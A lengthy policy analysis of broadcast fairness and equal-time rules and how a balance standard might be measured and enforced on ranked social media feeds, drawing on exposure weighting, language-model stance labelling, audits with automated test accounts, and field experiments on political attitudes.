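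Rulings are a poor measure of political pressure because a dispute never reaches a ruling if the station gives in. Much of the evidence for the older cases comes from internal memos, tapes and memoirs that became public later. Nobody knows how many similar conversations left no record or how many threats broadcasters ignored.

Four features of the American system made these episodes possible. The first is a vague standard. FCC staff reached opposite decisions on the same ABC complaint within six days, though no rule had changed. Even the equal time rule, the most precise of the broadcast standards, was easy to bend through its loosest part, the definition of a news interview.

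The regulator also decides when to act. Fly could keep newspapers off FM without denying any of their applications on the merits, and Carr could bring forward eight renewals without a violation. Gomez said of the revived ABC complaint that "the process is the punishment". A firm deadline for every complaint and a fixed renewal date would remove much of this power, but would also make genuine investigations harder.

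Regulators also owe their positions to politicians. Kennedy told a new FCC chairman, "It is important that stations be kept fair", without needing to name the stations he meant. Limiting each party to three seats doesn't help much if the chairman controls the agenda. In a June 2026 case about the president's power to dismiss commissioners, Justice Neil Gorsuch cited the FCC's threats over Kimmel as an example of what a powerful agency might do to a company that the president's party dislikes.

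Finally, the licence was worth far more than any programme, so even a small chance of losing a station in New York or Los Angeles can be enough to influence what a broadcaster airs. Clearer content rules would not remove this threat, because the pressure on ABC's licences came through an employment investigation and Roosevelt's pressure on newspapers through a question about ownership.

Companies that run ranking systems have no licence to lose, but a law could give them something equivalent. Samples and Matzko see this risk in Senator Hawley's 2019 bill, which tied platforms' protection from lawsuits to a certificate of political neutrality. At least four of the Federal Trade Commission's five members would have had to approve the certificate every two years. Although approval required votes from both parties, any two commissioners could have withheld the certificate and demanded changes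 to moderation in return, because the platforms would have started out unprotected. If the protection had been automatic and the commission had needed four votes to remove it, the same voting rule would have protected the platforms from a hostile majority.

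## Applying a balance rule to a ranked feed

A commission that had to certify a platform as politically neutral, as Senator Hawley's bill proposed, would need a way to tell a neutral feed from a slanted one. Broadcast regulators compared what each side got in a single schedule that went out to everyone. A feed has no such schedule, so even deciding what to compare is difficult.

### What changes without a schedule

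Ofcom can judge a complaint by watching a recording of what the audience saw, but a ranked feed differs for each user and every refresh produces another version. If 250 million people each refreshed ten times a day, a platform would produce 2.5 billion rankings daily, whereas Ofcom published 36 editorial decisions in all of 2025.

A station also chooses its speakers and can find someone to represent a missing side, as the FCC told KKHI to do. A ranking system orders posts that other people wrote. If 90% of posts about a ballot measure support it and 10% oppose it, giving both sides equal attention means showing each opposing post nine times as much as each supporting one. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that a recommender can't offer variety that the pool of available articles lacks. A platform could add material from outside, but that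 is closer to commissioning a programme than to ranking.

Listeners who disliked a broadcast could switch it off, but they couldn't change it. In a feed, each like or follow affects what the software shows next, which affects what the user likes. A one-sided feed may therefore reflect the user's tastes, the platform's ranking weights or both. A regulator would have to decide how much of the imbalance to blame on the platform.

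An advantage of software is that it leaves records. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to log what 9,386 volunteers saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. The study collected 196 million items, or about 21,000 per person, and 84 million likes, shares and other reactions. A platform can keep the same records for every user, along with the posts it considered and did not show. It can also rank the same posts again with one weight changed, whereas nobody could rerun a week of KKHI's broadcasts under a different station manager.

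### Counting posts and counting exposure

Suppose a feed shows ten posts about a ballot measure. The posts at ranks 1 to 5 support view A, and those at ranks 6 to 10 support view B. The feed is balanced by count. Researchers who study search engines often estimate exposure by giving each rank a weight of 1/log2(rank + 1), where log2 of a number is the power to which 2 must be raised to reach it. Rank 1 has a weight of 1/log2(2) = 1, and rank 3 has 1/log2(4) = 0.5.

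| Posts | Weights by rank | Total | Share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| View A, ranks 1 to 5 | 1.00, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 | 2.95 | 65% |
| View B, ranks 6 to 10 | 0.36, 0.33, 0.32, 0.30, 0.29 | 1.60 | 35% |

Alternating the two views doesn't quite solve the problem, because whichever goes first still gets 55%. The most even split gives A ranks 1, 6, 7, 9 and 10 and B the rest, which would look odd to readers. It is simpler to switch which side leads at each refresh and judge the total. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (2020) describes a contest for search systems that worked like this. Entrants received the same query many times and could return a different order each time, and the organisers measured each author's exposure across all the rankings.

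The 65% also depends on the weights, which are set by convention, not measured from how people read a particular feed. The TREC contest instead modelled a reader who works down the list and may stop at any point. If each reader has a 90% chance of going on to the next post, A gets 63% of the exposure in the ten-post example. At 70%, A gets 86%. If a rule capped either side at 70% of exposure, the platform would comply under the first assumption and break the rule under the second, with the same ten posts in the same order. The platform's own records of how long people looked at each post would be a better basis than either model.

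An imbalance of this size can arise without any political preference in the software. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) imagine six job applicants whose relevance to employers runs from 0.80 down to 0.75, with three men just ahead of three women. The average gap is 0.03. They say the women get 30% less exposure, but their exposure weights give the men 64% and the women 36%, so the women get about 45% less. Sorting by predicted replies can have the same effect if posts for A are very slightly more likely to draw a reply than posts for B.

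### One person's feed or everyone's

If one user sees ten posts, all for view A, and another sees ten, all for view B, each view gets half the exposure on the platform, but neither user has seen anything from the other side.

Broadcast regulators faced a milder form of this problem when they decided what to judge for balance. On major matters, Ofcom judges one programme or a few linked ones, while the FCC judged a station's overall output. Judging overall output is reasonable if people who heard one side could have heard the other by staying with the same station. Two users' feeds don't meet that condition, because neither user can see the other's feed.

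The closest equivalent to a station's output is therefore one person's feed over some period, such as the month that Arcom uses for French news channels. A total for the whole platform would also be easy to manipulate. CNews met its airtime shares partly by airing politicians overnight, and a platform could meet a quota for B by showing B's posts to people who already agree with them.

Applying the rule to each person's feed raises a different difficulty, since someone who follows only A's supporters has more or less asked for A. Lawmakers could leave posts from followed accounts alone and apply the rule only to posts from strangers that the software adds. But the ranking may also affect whom people follow. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about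 seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 11.7% of those moved to the ranked one followed a conservative account at the end, against 8.0% of those who stayed. That difference amounts to only about ten people. If it holds more widely, the ranking that the rule is supposed to check also partly determines which accounts people follow.

### Which balance, for which democracy

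Vrijenhoek and colleagues start from four theories of democracy and work out what each implies for a news recommender. One of their five measures, Representation, compares the mix of opinions a user sees with a target mix:

Representation = sum over all opinions of (target share × ln(target share ÷ share shown))

A score of 0 means the feed matches the target, and higher scores mean a worse fit. The theories differ in the target they set. The table gives each theory's score for a feed of five posts supporting A and five supporting B, drawn from a pool in which 80% of the posts support A and 20% support B.

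| Theory of democracy | What citizens need | Target mix (A/B) | Score of a 50/50 feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Freedom to follow their own interests | None | Not applicable |
| Participatory | A fair picture of opinion in society | 80/20 | 0.19 |
| Deliberative | Competing views on equal terms | 50/50 | 0 |
| Critical | Voices that would otherwise go unheard | 20/80 | 0.19 |

The same feed exactly meets one theory's target and misses those of two others by equal amounts in opposite directions. Broadcast law has used more than one of these targets. French airtime shares are roughly participatory because they follow each party's weight in the country. Italy's equal opportunities for competing lists late in a campaign are closer to the deliberative target.

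The other four measures also depend on the theory. Calibration compares the topics and difficulty of the articles with what the user has read before. Fragmentation measures how little the news stories that different users see overlap. It can be high under the liberal theory but should be low under the other three, since citizens who have no stories in common can't easily argue about them. Fragmentation covers the choice of subjects, which Britain's rules leave out, but it doesn't measure whether the shared subjects are the important ones. Activation estimates how emotional the writing is. A deliberative recommender should favour calm articles and a critical one angry articles. Alternative Voices compares how often people from minority groups are mentioned with their presence in the pool, which requires someone to decide who belongs to a minority.

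Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't rank the four theories. They think each media company should choose among them. A legislature that wrote one of these measures into law would make that choice for every company.

All of their measures except Fragmentation ignore order, which is a technical weakness when they are applied to feeds. The ten-post feed scores a perfect 0 against a 50/50 target whichever side is on top. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) points to a later framework, RADio, that takes rank into account. Using the 65% and 35% exposure shares in the formula above raises the score from 0 to about 0.05.

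The result also depends on whether each feed is scored separately or the feeds are combined first. Suppose one user sees nine posts in ten favoring A and another sees nine in ten favoring B. Against a 50/50 target, each feed scores 0.51, so the average is 0.51. Combining the posts before scoring them gives 0. Vrijenhoek and colleagues write that the total of all recommendations should be complete, not each one separately, but their formula averages the separate scores. A regulator using the formula would therefore find an imbalance here, even though the combined feeds meet the stated goal.

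Singh and Joachims start with the people being ranked, not the reader. One version of their approach gives two groups equal exposure, which *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) expresses as an exposure ratio of 1. Another makes exposure proportional to relevance. In a feed, relevance usually means predicted engagement, so the second version would give more exposure to the side whose supporters are more active.

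### Approval across a divide

*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines the aim of bridging-based ranking as more mutual understanding and trust between people who disagree. This kind of ranking does not try to give each side a share of the feed. Its best-known signal is diverse approval, or approval of an item by people who would normally disagree. Community Notes, the X feature that attaches corrections to posts, already uses this signal and shows a note publicly only if raters with different viewpoints have found it helpful.

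In a simple version, each post's score is the lower of its approval rates on the two sides.

| Post | Approval among A's supporters | Approval among B's supporters | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on B | 90% | 6% | 48% | 6% |
| Explanation of a compromise | 40% | 42% | 41% | 40% |
| Picture of a cat | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Ranking posts by the average puts the attack above the compromise, and ranking them by the lower figure reverses that order. The cat post ranks first under both rules. Ovadya and Thorburn list shallow content as an open problem, along with "bridging-bait", meaning posts written to score well without bridging anything.

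Bridging relies on agreement across a divide being a good sign, which it often is. But it would have disadvantaged a cause such as desegregation in Mississippi in 1962, when many of WLBT's white viewers would have marked down any post supporting James Meredith. Ovadya and Thorburn stress that they want better conflict, not less of it. Even so, a view that one side rejects completely will stay near the bottom of the feed, however good the argument for it, and the critical theory of democracy is largely an objection to that.

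They also doubt the idea behind an ordinary balance rule. They call the evidence for simply exposing people to diverse sources questionable, because some research suggests that indiscriminately showing people posts from their opponents can make relations worse.

Stray and colleagues have shown that bridging can run on live feeds. One of their five experimental versions replaced posts about politics or social issues with posts that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable. Another moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The first relied on a model's prediction of approval from the two sides and the second on the tone of the writing, so neither used actual approval.

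### Deciding what a post is about and whose side it takes

Most of these measures can be used only after someone has labelled each post as A, B or neither. FCC staff labelled broadcasts by ear, a few seconds at a time. A platform would have to use language models to find the posts about public controversies and then decide which side each one takes.

*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the first step, finding controversial posts, using 200 posts by politicians. Of the posts flagged by the best model, the small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 86% were controversial, but it found only 65% of the controversial posts. The two people who labelled the posts for comparison had a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For two equally common categories, that means agreeing about 82% of the time.

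In the second step, a larger model judged whether replies to politicians' posts supported or opposed them. It correctly judged 31 of 35 direct replies and 28 of 35 comments on quoted posts. If a platform's software made errors in both steps at these rates, independently of each other, it would find and correctly classify only 52% to 58% of the controversial posts. Stronger models may do better, but a platform that labels every post has a reason to use cheaper ones.

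Politicians' views are probably easy to identify, because politicians usually want readers to know where they stand. Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, studied a political forum where people are sarcastic and leave a lot unsaid. Their best accuracy, 74%, required a summary of the author's leanings and habits drawn from earlier posts. A platform enforcing balance this accurately would have to keep a political profile of everyone who posts, and European data protection law treats political opinions as sensitive information.

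How these errors affect a finding of breach depends on their pattern. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which push the labels in a consistent direction. If 80% of the posts in a feed support A and the software mislabels a random 20% of all posts, it will report 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% for A, and a rule with a 70% limit would miss a clear breach. If the software mistakes 20% of A's posts for B's but makes no errors the other way, a balanced feed will appear to favour B by 60 to 40. Labelling more posts doesn't correct either result.

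Actual models make systematic errors. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three of them on a set of posts about abortion, 67.5% of which human labellers had marked as opposed. Zephyr marked 27.9% as opposed, and Mistral and Qwen each marked 43.9%. All three mislabelled posts with strong opinions as neutral. A rule that treated a feed as one-sided when more than half its posts took the same position would flag this set under the human labels but not under any of the models' labels. *PolitiSky24* (2025) found nearly the opposite error in Bluesky posts about American politics. The most common mistake, in 19.2% of cases, was to read a neutral post as favourable, typically because the post passed on good news about a candidate without endorsing them.

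Using a better model doesn't remove the problem. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that even frontier models disagree about labels, so the choice of model can change the result of an analysis. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes the worst case, in which human and model labels both show statistically significant differences, but in opposite directions. A platform accused of favouring A could rerun the analysis with another model and report that it favoured B.

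A regulator can correct for known error rates. In the random example, (0.68 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.20) recovers the true 80%. But the regulator would need separate error rates for each side and subject, so it would have to pay people to label fresh samples. It would also have to commit to the model and the instructions before anyone knew the result. Labelling authors instead of posts would be cheaper. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest using party spokespeople as an approximation, which is close to what France does with airtime. This method would miss partisan commentators, just as the French count missed Éric Zemmour.

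### A complaint about a feed nobody else saw

Hardly any of the complaints that reached the FCC in 1980 led to a ruling against a station, and the hardest thing to prove was that the station had never aired the other side. A feed user would find this easier to prove, because only she sees her feed and the platform has a complete log of it. If the law set a standard for each person's feed, she could request a month's log and have someone count the items on each side.

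She probably won't ask, though, because people whose feeds contain only A may be content with them or not notice what is missing. The KKHI complaint came from the opposing campaign, but opponents of a ballot measure today cannot see the feeds of voters who receive only the other side's posts.

If a balance standard applies to the platform as a whole, one user's feed is almost no evidence of a breach. Suppose a ranking system is fair overall but by chance gives one user in a thousand a very one-sided month. On a platform with 250 million users, 250,000 people could truthfully report a slanted feed even though the platform had met the standard.

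A group could pool its members' feeds, much as the petitioners against WLBT monitored a typical week of its programmes. Browser extensions make this possible, but the samples are small and unrepresentative. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 599 of the 4,965 people who finished ran the extension that captured their feeds at the end. Stray and colleagues had 17,095 people install their extension and kept 9,386 in the final sample, but couldn't see what anyone read in a mobile app. Individual complaints are better suited to mistakes about a single post, such as when the software labels a news report as campaigning, because the evidence is in the post itself.

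### Audits with test accounts

An auditor can simulate users instead of recruiting them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. The language model GPT-4o operated each account according to one of 14 fixed descriptions of a person's background and politics, choosing which accounts to follow and which posts to like. Each account had eight sessions a day, half on the ranked "For You" feed and half on the chronological "Following" feed.

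The table shows how much more or less often each kind of post appeared in the ranked feed. An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance.

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Change in For You, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
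| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |

Whether this counts as a breach depends on the comparison. Both feeds would breach a rule requiring equal exposure, because right-leaning posts outnumbered left-leaning ones by more than two to one even in the chronological feed, which involves no scoring. The ratio rose to about three to one in the ranked feed, so only that feed would breach a rule against amplification. But the chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline, because the test accounts chose whom to follow from a page of X's suggestions.

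The result is more convincing because a different method produced a similar one. Gauthier and colleagues captured real users' feeds in 2023 and found that X's software promoted conservative posts and demoted those from traditional news media. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues set up hundreds of TikTok test accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia and recorded about 394,000 videos for *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025).

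Test accounts also help show who is responsible for a one-sided feed. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* gives the two usual explanations, that software steers people or that people choose material that suits their views. An auditor can keep an account's behaviour the same and change one thing the platform sees, as Morosini and colleagues did with age, gender and location. Averaged over all 14 types of user, the changes had almost no reliable effect, but for particular types they shifted the feed in different directions. Of 252 such effects, 26 were statistically significant, about twice as many as expected by chance. Morosini and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory, with only 20 accounts in each group, but it suggests that a platform could pass a test of averages while treating some groups very differently.

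Reading the code can't replace this kind of test. According to Leibniz-HBI, earlier versions of X's code visibly favored Elon Musk's posts and included measurements that distinguished Republican from Democratic posts. A trained model, Grok, now controls the selection, so any similar preference would be hidden in its parameters. Publishing the code does help auditors tell when to test again. PPC Land (2026) reports that Musk promised a new release every four weeks when X published its code in January. A finding from November 2024 may no longer apply to a system that has changed so often since.

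Regulators could run a standard set of test accounts and repeat the test after each change, as Morosini and colleagues suggest. The accounts would have to pass for ordinary users, because a platform that recognised them could show them a more balanced feed. The accounts in the 2024 study paused between actions as a person would and connected from internet addresses that matched their supposed homes. But they were new accounts run by a language model, and X may treat people who have used it for ten years differently. Measuring how the ranking affects those people would require an experiment on their own feeds, using the company's logs.

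## Effects on what audiences know and believe

Test accounts can show that a feed favours one side, but not whether it changes anyone's mind. Evidence on that comes from broadcasting, where rules and channel line-ups changed what large audiences saw, and from social media studies in which researchers altered individual users' feeds and surveyed them afterwards.

### Replies to cigarette advertising

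The clearest case of a balance rule changing a whole country's broadcasts began when John Banzhaf, a young lawyer, asked the New York television station WCBS-TV for free time to answer cigarette commercials. According to the court opinion in his case, published by Justia, he argued that commercials showing youthful or sophisticated people enjoying cigarettes implied that smoking was desirable, which was one side of a controversial issue.

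The station had already run programmes on the health risks of smoking. On 2 June 1967 the FCC told it that these did not offset five to ten minutes of cigarette advertising a day, according to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy. The FCC refused Banzhaf's request for roughly equal time. It asked the station to give the other side "a significant amount of time" and left the amount to the station's reasonable judgment, as it usually did under the Fairness Doctrine.

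Health charities and the US Public Health Service produced the anti-smoking messages, which ran from July 1967 until Congress's ban on broadcast cigarette advertising took effect in January 1971. *The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking* (Lewit, Coate and Grossman, 1981) counts 1,300 messages on the three networks in 1968 and 1,560 in 1970. It values the 1970 airtime at $75 million, about a third of what the cigarette commercials were worth. The Cato Institute gives a lower figure of $50 million a year.

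Cigarette consumption per adult fell in every year that the anti-smoking messages ran. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, a chapter of the US Surgeon General's 1989 report, reviews studies of the causes. Most found that the messages reduced consumption, with estimates ranging from a small effect to 14%, but at least one found no separate effect. The economist Hamilton estimated in 1972 that the messages cut consumption by 531 cigarettes per adult a year, while cigarette advertising raised it by 95. If he was right, the ban on broadcast cigarette commercials helped the tobacco companies, because it also ended the stations' duty to air replies. Other economists found no support for that conclusion.

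The estimates vary so much because the rule applied to every station at once, leaving no unaffected part of the country for comparison, and because other influences on smoking were changing too. The Surgeon General had published the first official report on smoking and health in 1964, and the study that found no effect attributed the whole decline to a delayed response to that report. Cigarette prices also rose faster than inflation every year from 1964 to 1972, partly because states raised cigarette taxes.

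Lewit and colleagues got closer to an answer by looking at individuals. They used a government health survey that had asked 6,768 young people aged 12 to 17 whether they smoked, and analysed 5,308 of them after dropping incomplete records and a few small groups. About a third of the interviews took place in the sixteen months before the messages began, and the rest while they were on the air. The smoking rate was 14.6% before the messages and, allowing for family background and cigarette prices, 3.0 percentage points lower while they aired. The drop was 5.2 points in the first year, 2.1 in the second and 2.6 in the third, but the drops in the second and third years could be due to chance. The Surgeon General's chapter reports the first-year result as a fall of 5.2 percent, but a drop of 5.2 points from 14.6% is a fall of more than a third.

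This is still a before-and-after comparison, and the survey covered too short a period to estimate any underlying trend. Before July 1967, each extra hour of daily television was associated with a 1.1-percentage-point higher chance that a teenager smoked. While the messages were on the air, the figure fell to 0.3 percentage points. This second result is harder to explain by a general change in attitudes to smoking, which would not obviously have affected heavy television viewers more than others, though it might have. The messages had little or no effect on how much existing smokers smoked.

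The messages countered a sales pitch with health information, so their success is weak evidence about political argument. The FCC eventually stopped treating the health effects of smoking as a controversial issue. Tobacco companies challenged that change in a 1971 court case, also published by Justia, and lost. They had complained that the agency gave no objective standard for deciding when a controversy ends.

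### What partisan news leaves out

The best evidence on what happens when people change the political news they watch comes from an experiment on cable television. In 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, which leans right, to watch CNN. In an interview for Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, they explain that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN. They invited these households to take paid surveys, asked who would be willing to watch another channel for a few hours a week, and randomly chose which of those who agreed would be paid to watch CNN.

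According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, a study paid 304 people $15 an hour to watch CNN, provided they passed quizzes on the programmes, and compared them with a group of 459. Between 31 August and 25 September 2020, the paid group on average watched 5.8 hours a week and answered 12.4 of 15 quiz questions correctly.

CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) reports that 92% of the participants identified as Republican and that they said they watched 14 hours of Fox a week. Even so, the paid viewers were 13 points less likely than the others to agree that many more police officers would be shot by Black Lives Matter activists if Joe Biden won the election. They were also 11 points less likely to think it more important for the president to contain violent protesters than to deal with the coronavirus. Their rating of Donald Trump fell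 by 3 points on a 100-point scale. They did not change party or shift their views on race, climate change or policing, and the researchers found no effect on how they voted.

Broockman and Kalla trace many of these effects to what each channel chose to cover. In those weeks CNN concentrated on Covid and the integrity of the election, and Fox on race and protests. Both channels left things out. Kalla said that Fox covered the Abraham Accords, in which the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain normalised relations with Israel, about fifteen times as much as CNN did. Britain's impartiality rules would mostly fail to prevent omissions like these, because they let channels choose their subjects. A rule that balanced the posts on each subject in a feed would mostly fail in the same way.

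Two months later, the effects had "largely receded" because most participants had gone back to their old viewing, Broockman and Kalla wrote in a passage quoted by News Literacy Matters' *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes* (2022). A month of different news can evidently change what committed partisans believe, but the participants had to be paid to watch it.

The experiment paid Fox viewers to watch CNN but not the reverse, because the researchers couldn't afford to do both. It included only people who had said they were willing to switch. The paid group also watched less Fox, so it is unclear how much of the change came from seeing CNN and how much from missing Fox. According to PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, the version published in the Journal of Politics in 2025 emphasizes learning and more moderate attitudes about the subjects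 CNN covered.

### Channel numbers and votes

Unless researchers pay people to change what they watch, they need something that affects viewing but is unrelated to viewers' politics. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) uses the channel numbers that cable companies assign. A channel at position 25 gets more viewers than the same channel at position 65. When Fox News launched in the mid-1990s, its position in each town depended on when the local cable company upgraded its equipment and which other new channels it was adding.

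The method fails if cable companies gave Fox better positions in conservative towns. Martin and Yurukoglu found that Fox's cable position did not predict how a county had voted in 1996, before the channel had spread. It also did not predict how much local satellite subscribers watched Fox. Their line-up was the same nationwide, so if local taste had determined the cable position, they should have watched more Fox in places where its cable position was better.

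Improving Fox's channel position by one standard deviation added about 2.5 minutes of Fox viewing a week. Among voters whose viewing changed for this reason, the extra viewing raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points. The equivalent estimate for MSNBC, which moved left during the period, was close to zero but imprecise.

Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which people choose channels that suit their views and the channels in turn move those views. They used it to estimate how much lower the Republican vote would have been without Fox on cable:

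| Election | Estimated fall in the Republican share |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.46 points |
| 2004 | 3.59 points |
| 2008 | 6.34 points |

The effect grows because Fox gained viewers and moved further right. The 2000 figure is close to estimates from an earlier method that compared towns with and without the channel, and a shift of that size in Florida would have changed who became president. The later figures are less reliable because nearly every cable subscriber could get Fox by 2008, so the model had to predict what would have happened without it from small differences in viewing.

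A channel line-up is a simple kind of ranking. Every subscriber in an area gets the same list, yet a channel's position still affects what people watch and how some of them vote. The FCC acted on the idea that position matters when it approved Comcast's merger with NBC Universal and required Comcast to place independent news channels such as Bloomberg next to MSNBC and CNN. The rule governed the order of the channels but not the content of their programmes.

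The model also predicted that Fox would have attracted its largest audience with a much more centrist slant. If so, competition for viewers doesn't fully explain its actual slant, and ownership or editorial preference must account for some of it.

### Public broadcasting and political knowledge

None of this shows whether rules that require serious, impartial news leave people better informed, a question researchers have studied by comparing countries. For a 2009 article, James Curran and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Britain, Denmark and Finland and analysed the news they got. Public television gave more attention to public affairs and international news than the American market system did. The gap in knowledge between advantaged and disadvantaged people was also smaller in the countries with strong public broadcasters. But the four countries differ in many other ways,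 such as their schools, that could also affect this gap.

In a 2013 article, Stuart Soroka and colleagues matched people who watched public news with similar people in the same country who watched commercial news. Public news viewers generally knew more about current affairs, but not in every country. The advantage varied with the broadcaster's legal independence and public funding, which fits the German and Italian experience of political control. However, matching can only account for differences that a survey records, and people who already follow politics may prefer public channels.

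These comparisons also measure the combined effect of funding, scheduling, independence and impartiality. In Britain, commercial television news must meet the same impartiality standard as BBC news, so any difference in knowledge between their audiences would have to come from something else, such as how much hard news each channel airs and when.

### Changing whose posts people see

Experiments on feeds can isolate the effect of one change at a time. Academics worked with Meta to run the first large ones on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In the test closest to a balance rule, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users over three months. Users saw more posts from the other side and less uncivil language. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including hostility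 to the other party and belief in false claims.

Other teams in the same project gave users a chronological feed or removed reshared posts, and also found no change in political attitudes. Removing reshares did reduce users' knowledge of the news, probably because they had been getting much of it from reshared posts. These results are six years old and the feeds have since changed, but they made it harder to believe that changing the mix of sources would quickly change opinions.

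The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues in the summer of 2023 suggests a reason for the lack of effect. It moved some people onto the ranked feed and others off it. Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, the half who switched to the ranked one moved to the right over about seven weeks:

- 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 19.6% of those who stayed.
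- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.
- A combined index of their views on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations.

A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* that such effects are small by convention but appeared after only seven weeks.

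Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. The other 3,759 people had been using the ranked feed, and the half who moved to the chronological one kept roughly the same views as those who stayed. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because ranking changes whom people follow. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people newly exposed to the ranking contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. A user who turns the ranking off still follows those accounts. The 60% figure comes from the small part of the sample that ran the researchers' browser extension. The 2020 experiments also switched a ranking off, so they could have missed the same kind of effect.

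This seems to conflict with the CNN experiment, whose effects faded within two months, but in both cases people's views followed what they kept seeing. The Fox viewers returned to Fox, and the X users kept following their new accounts. The X result is discouraging for regulators because by the time they order a platform to correct a one-sided feed, its users might already follow accounts with the same slant.

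The people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older, more educated and more interested in news than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and found the same pattern, but people who choose an unranked feed may differ in ways the survey didn't record. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly moved, even though the ranking raised the conservative share of their political posts from 5.4% to 9.3%.

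One of the five versions that Stray and colleagues tested on Facebook, Reddit and X comes closest to the Fairness Doctrine's first duty, to cover public issues. It added posts from 95 reputable news outlets with varied politics, matched to subjects the user already followed, to make up as much as 15% of the feed. The 1,444 people who got this version became slightly less hostile to the other party, by 0.044 standard deviations. They did not score significantly better on news knowledge, which the version was designed to improve, and they reported worse experiences on the platforms than the control group.

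Limited exposure may explain why these users showed no gain in knowledge. The CNN viewers watched nearly six hours a week and knew that a quiz was coming, while these users scrolled past extra headlines on a desktop computer and did most of their reading on phones, which the experiment couldn't reach. An earlier study by Levy, which asked Facebook users to subscribe to outlets with opposing political views, also found a drop in hostility of about 0.03 standard deviations. The similar results make a small effect more believable.

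### Changing how hostile the posts are

A ranking can also push down the most hostile political posts, whichever party they favor. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on X in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model scored each political post for eight features, including contempt for the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and flagged posts that showed at least four. These made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

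The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that reordered X's ranked feed as it loaded. The extension left the feed unchanged for the first three days. Over the next seven, one group saw 91% fewer of the posts flagged as hostile than its controls did, and another saw 23% more. Everyone then rated the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The group that saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than its controls did, and the group that saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. In surveys placed in the feed, the first group also reported less anger and sadness and the second reported more, but these differences were gone by the final survey.

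The first change moved about 85 posts per user per day down the feed and the second moved about 11 up, yet their effects on warmth were nearly equal and opposite. This may mean that moving a few hostile posts up does as much harm as moving many down does good, or it may be noise. The 95% confidence interval for the first change's effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero.

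Piccardi and colleagues equate their effects to about three years of change in Americans' feelings towards the other party. That comparison makes a two-degree shift on a 100-degree scale sound larger than it is, and it compares a lasting trend with a rating taken the day after a week-long test. Participants' feeds also had to contain at least 5% political posts, so the result may not apply to users who see little politics.

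Stray and colleagues ran their experiment for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, which makes it a better test of whether such effects last. With all five versions pooled, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, as participants felt a little warmer towards the other side and a little cooler towards their own. The study's index of hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Support for partisan violence and empathy for the other side did not change significantly.

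Moving up posts with qualities such as compassion had no significant effect by itself. A version that also pushed down insults and outrage reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations. This fits Piccardi's result, but the difference between the two versions was too small to be sure of. The version that picked posts both parties would value, the closest to bridging-based ranking, had no significant effect on hostility. Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes in advance and found significant changes in three. Testing ten outcomes at the usual 5% threshold will produce a false positive fairly often, though the estimated effect on hostility was in the same direction for all five versions.

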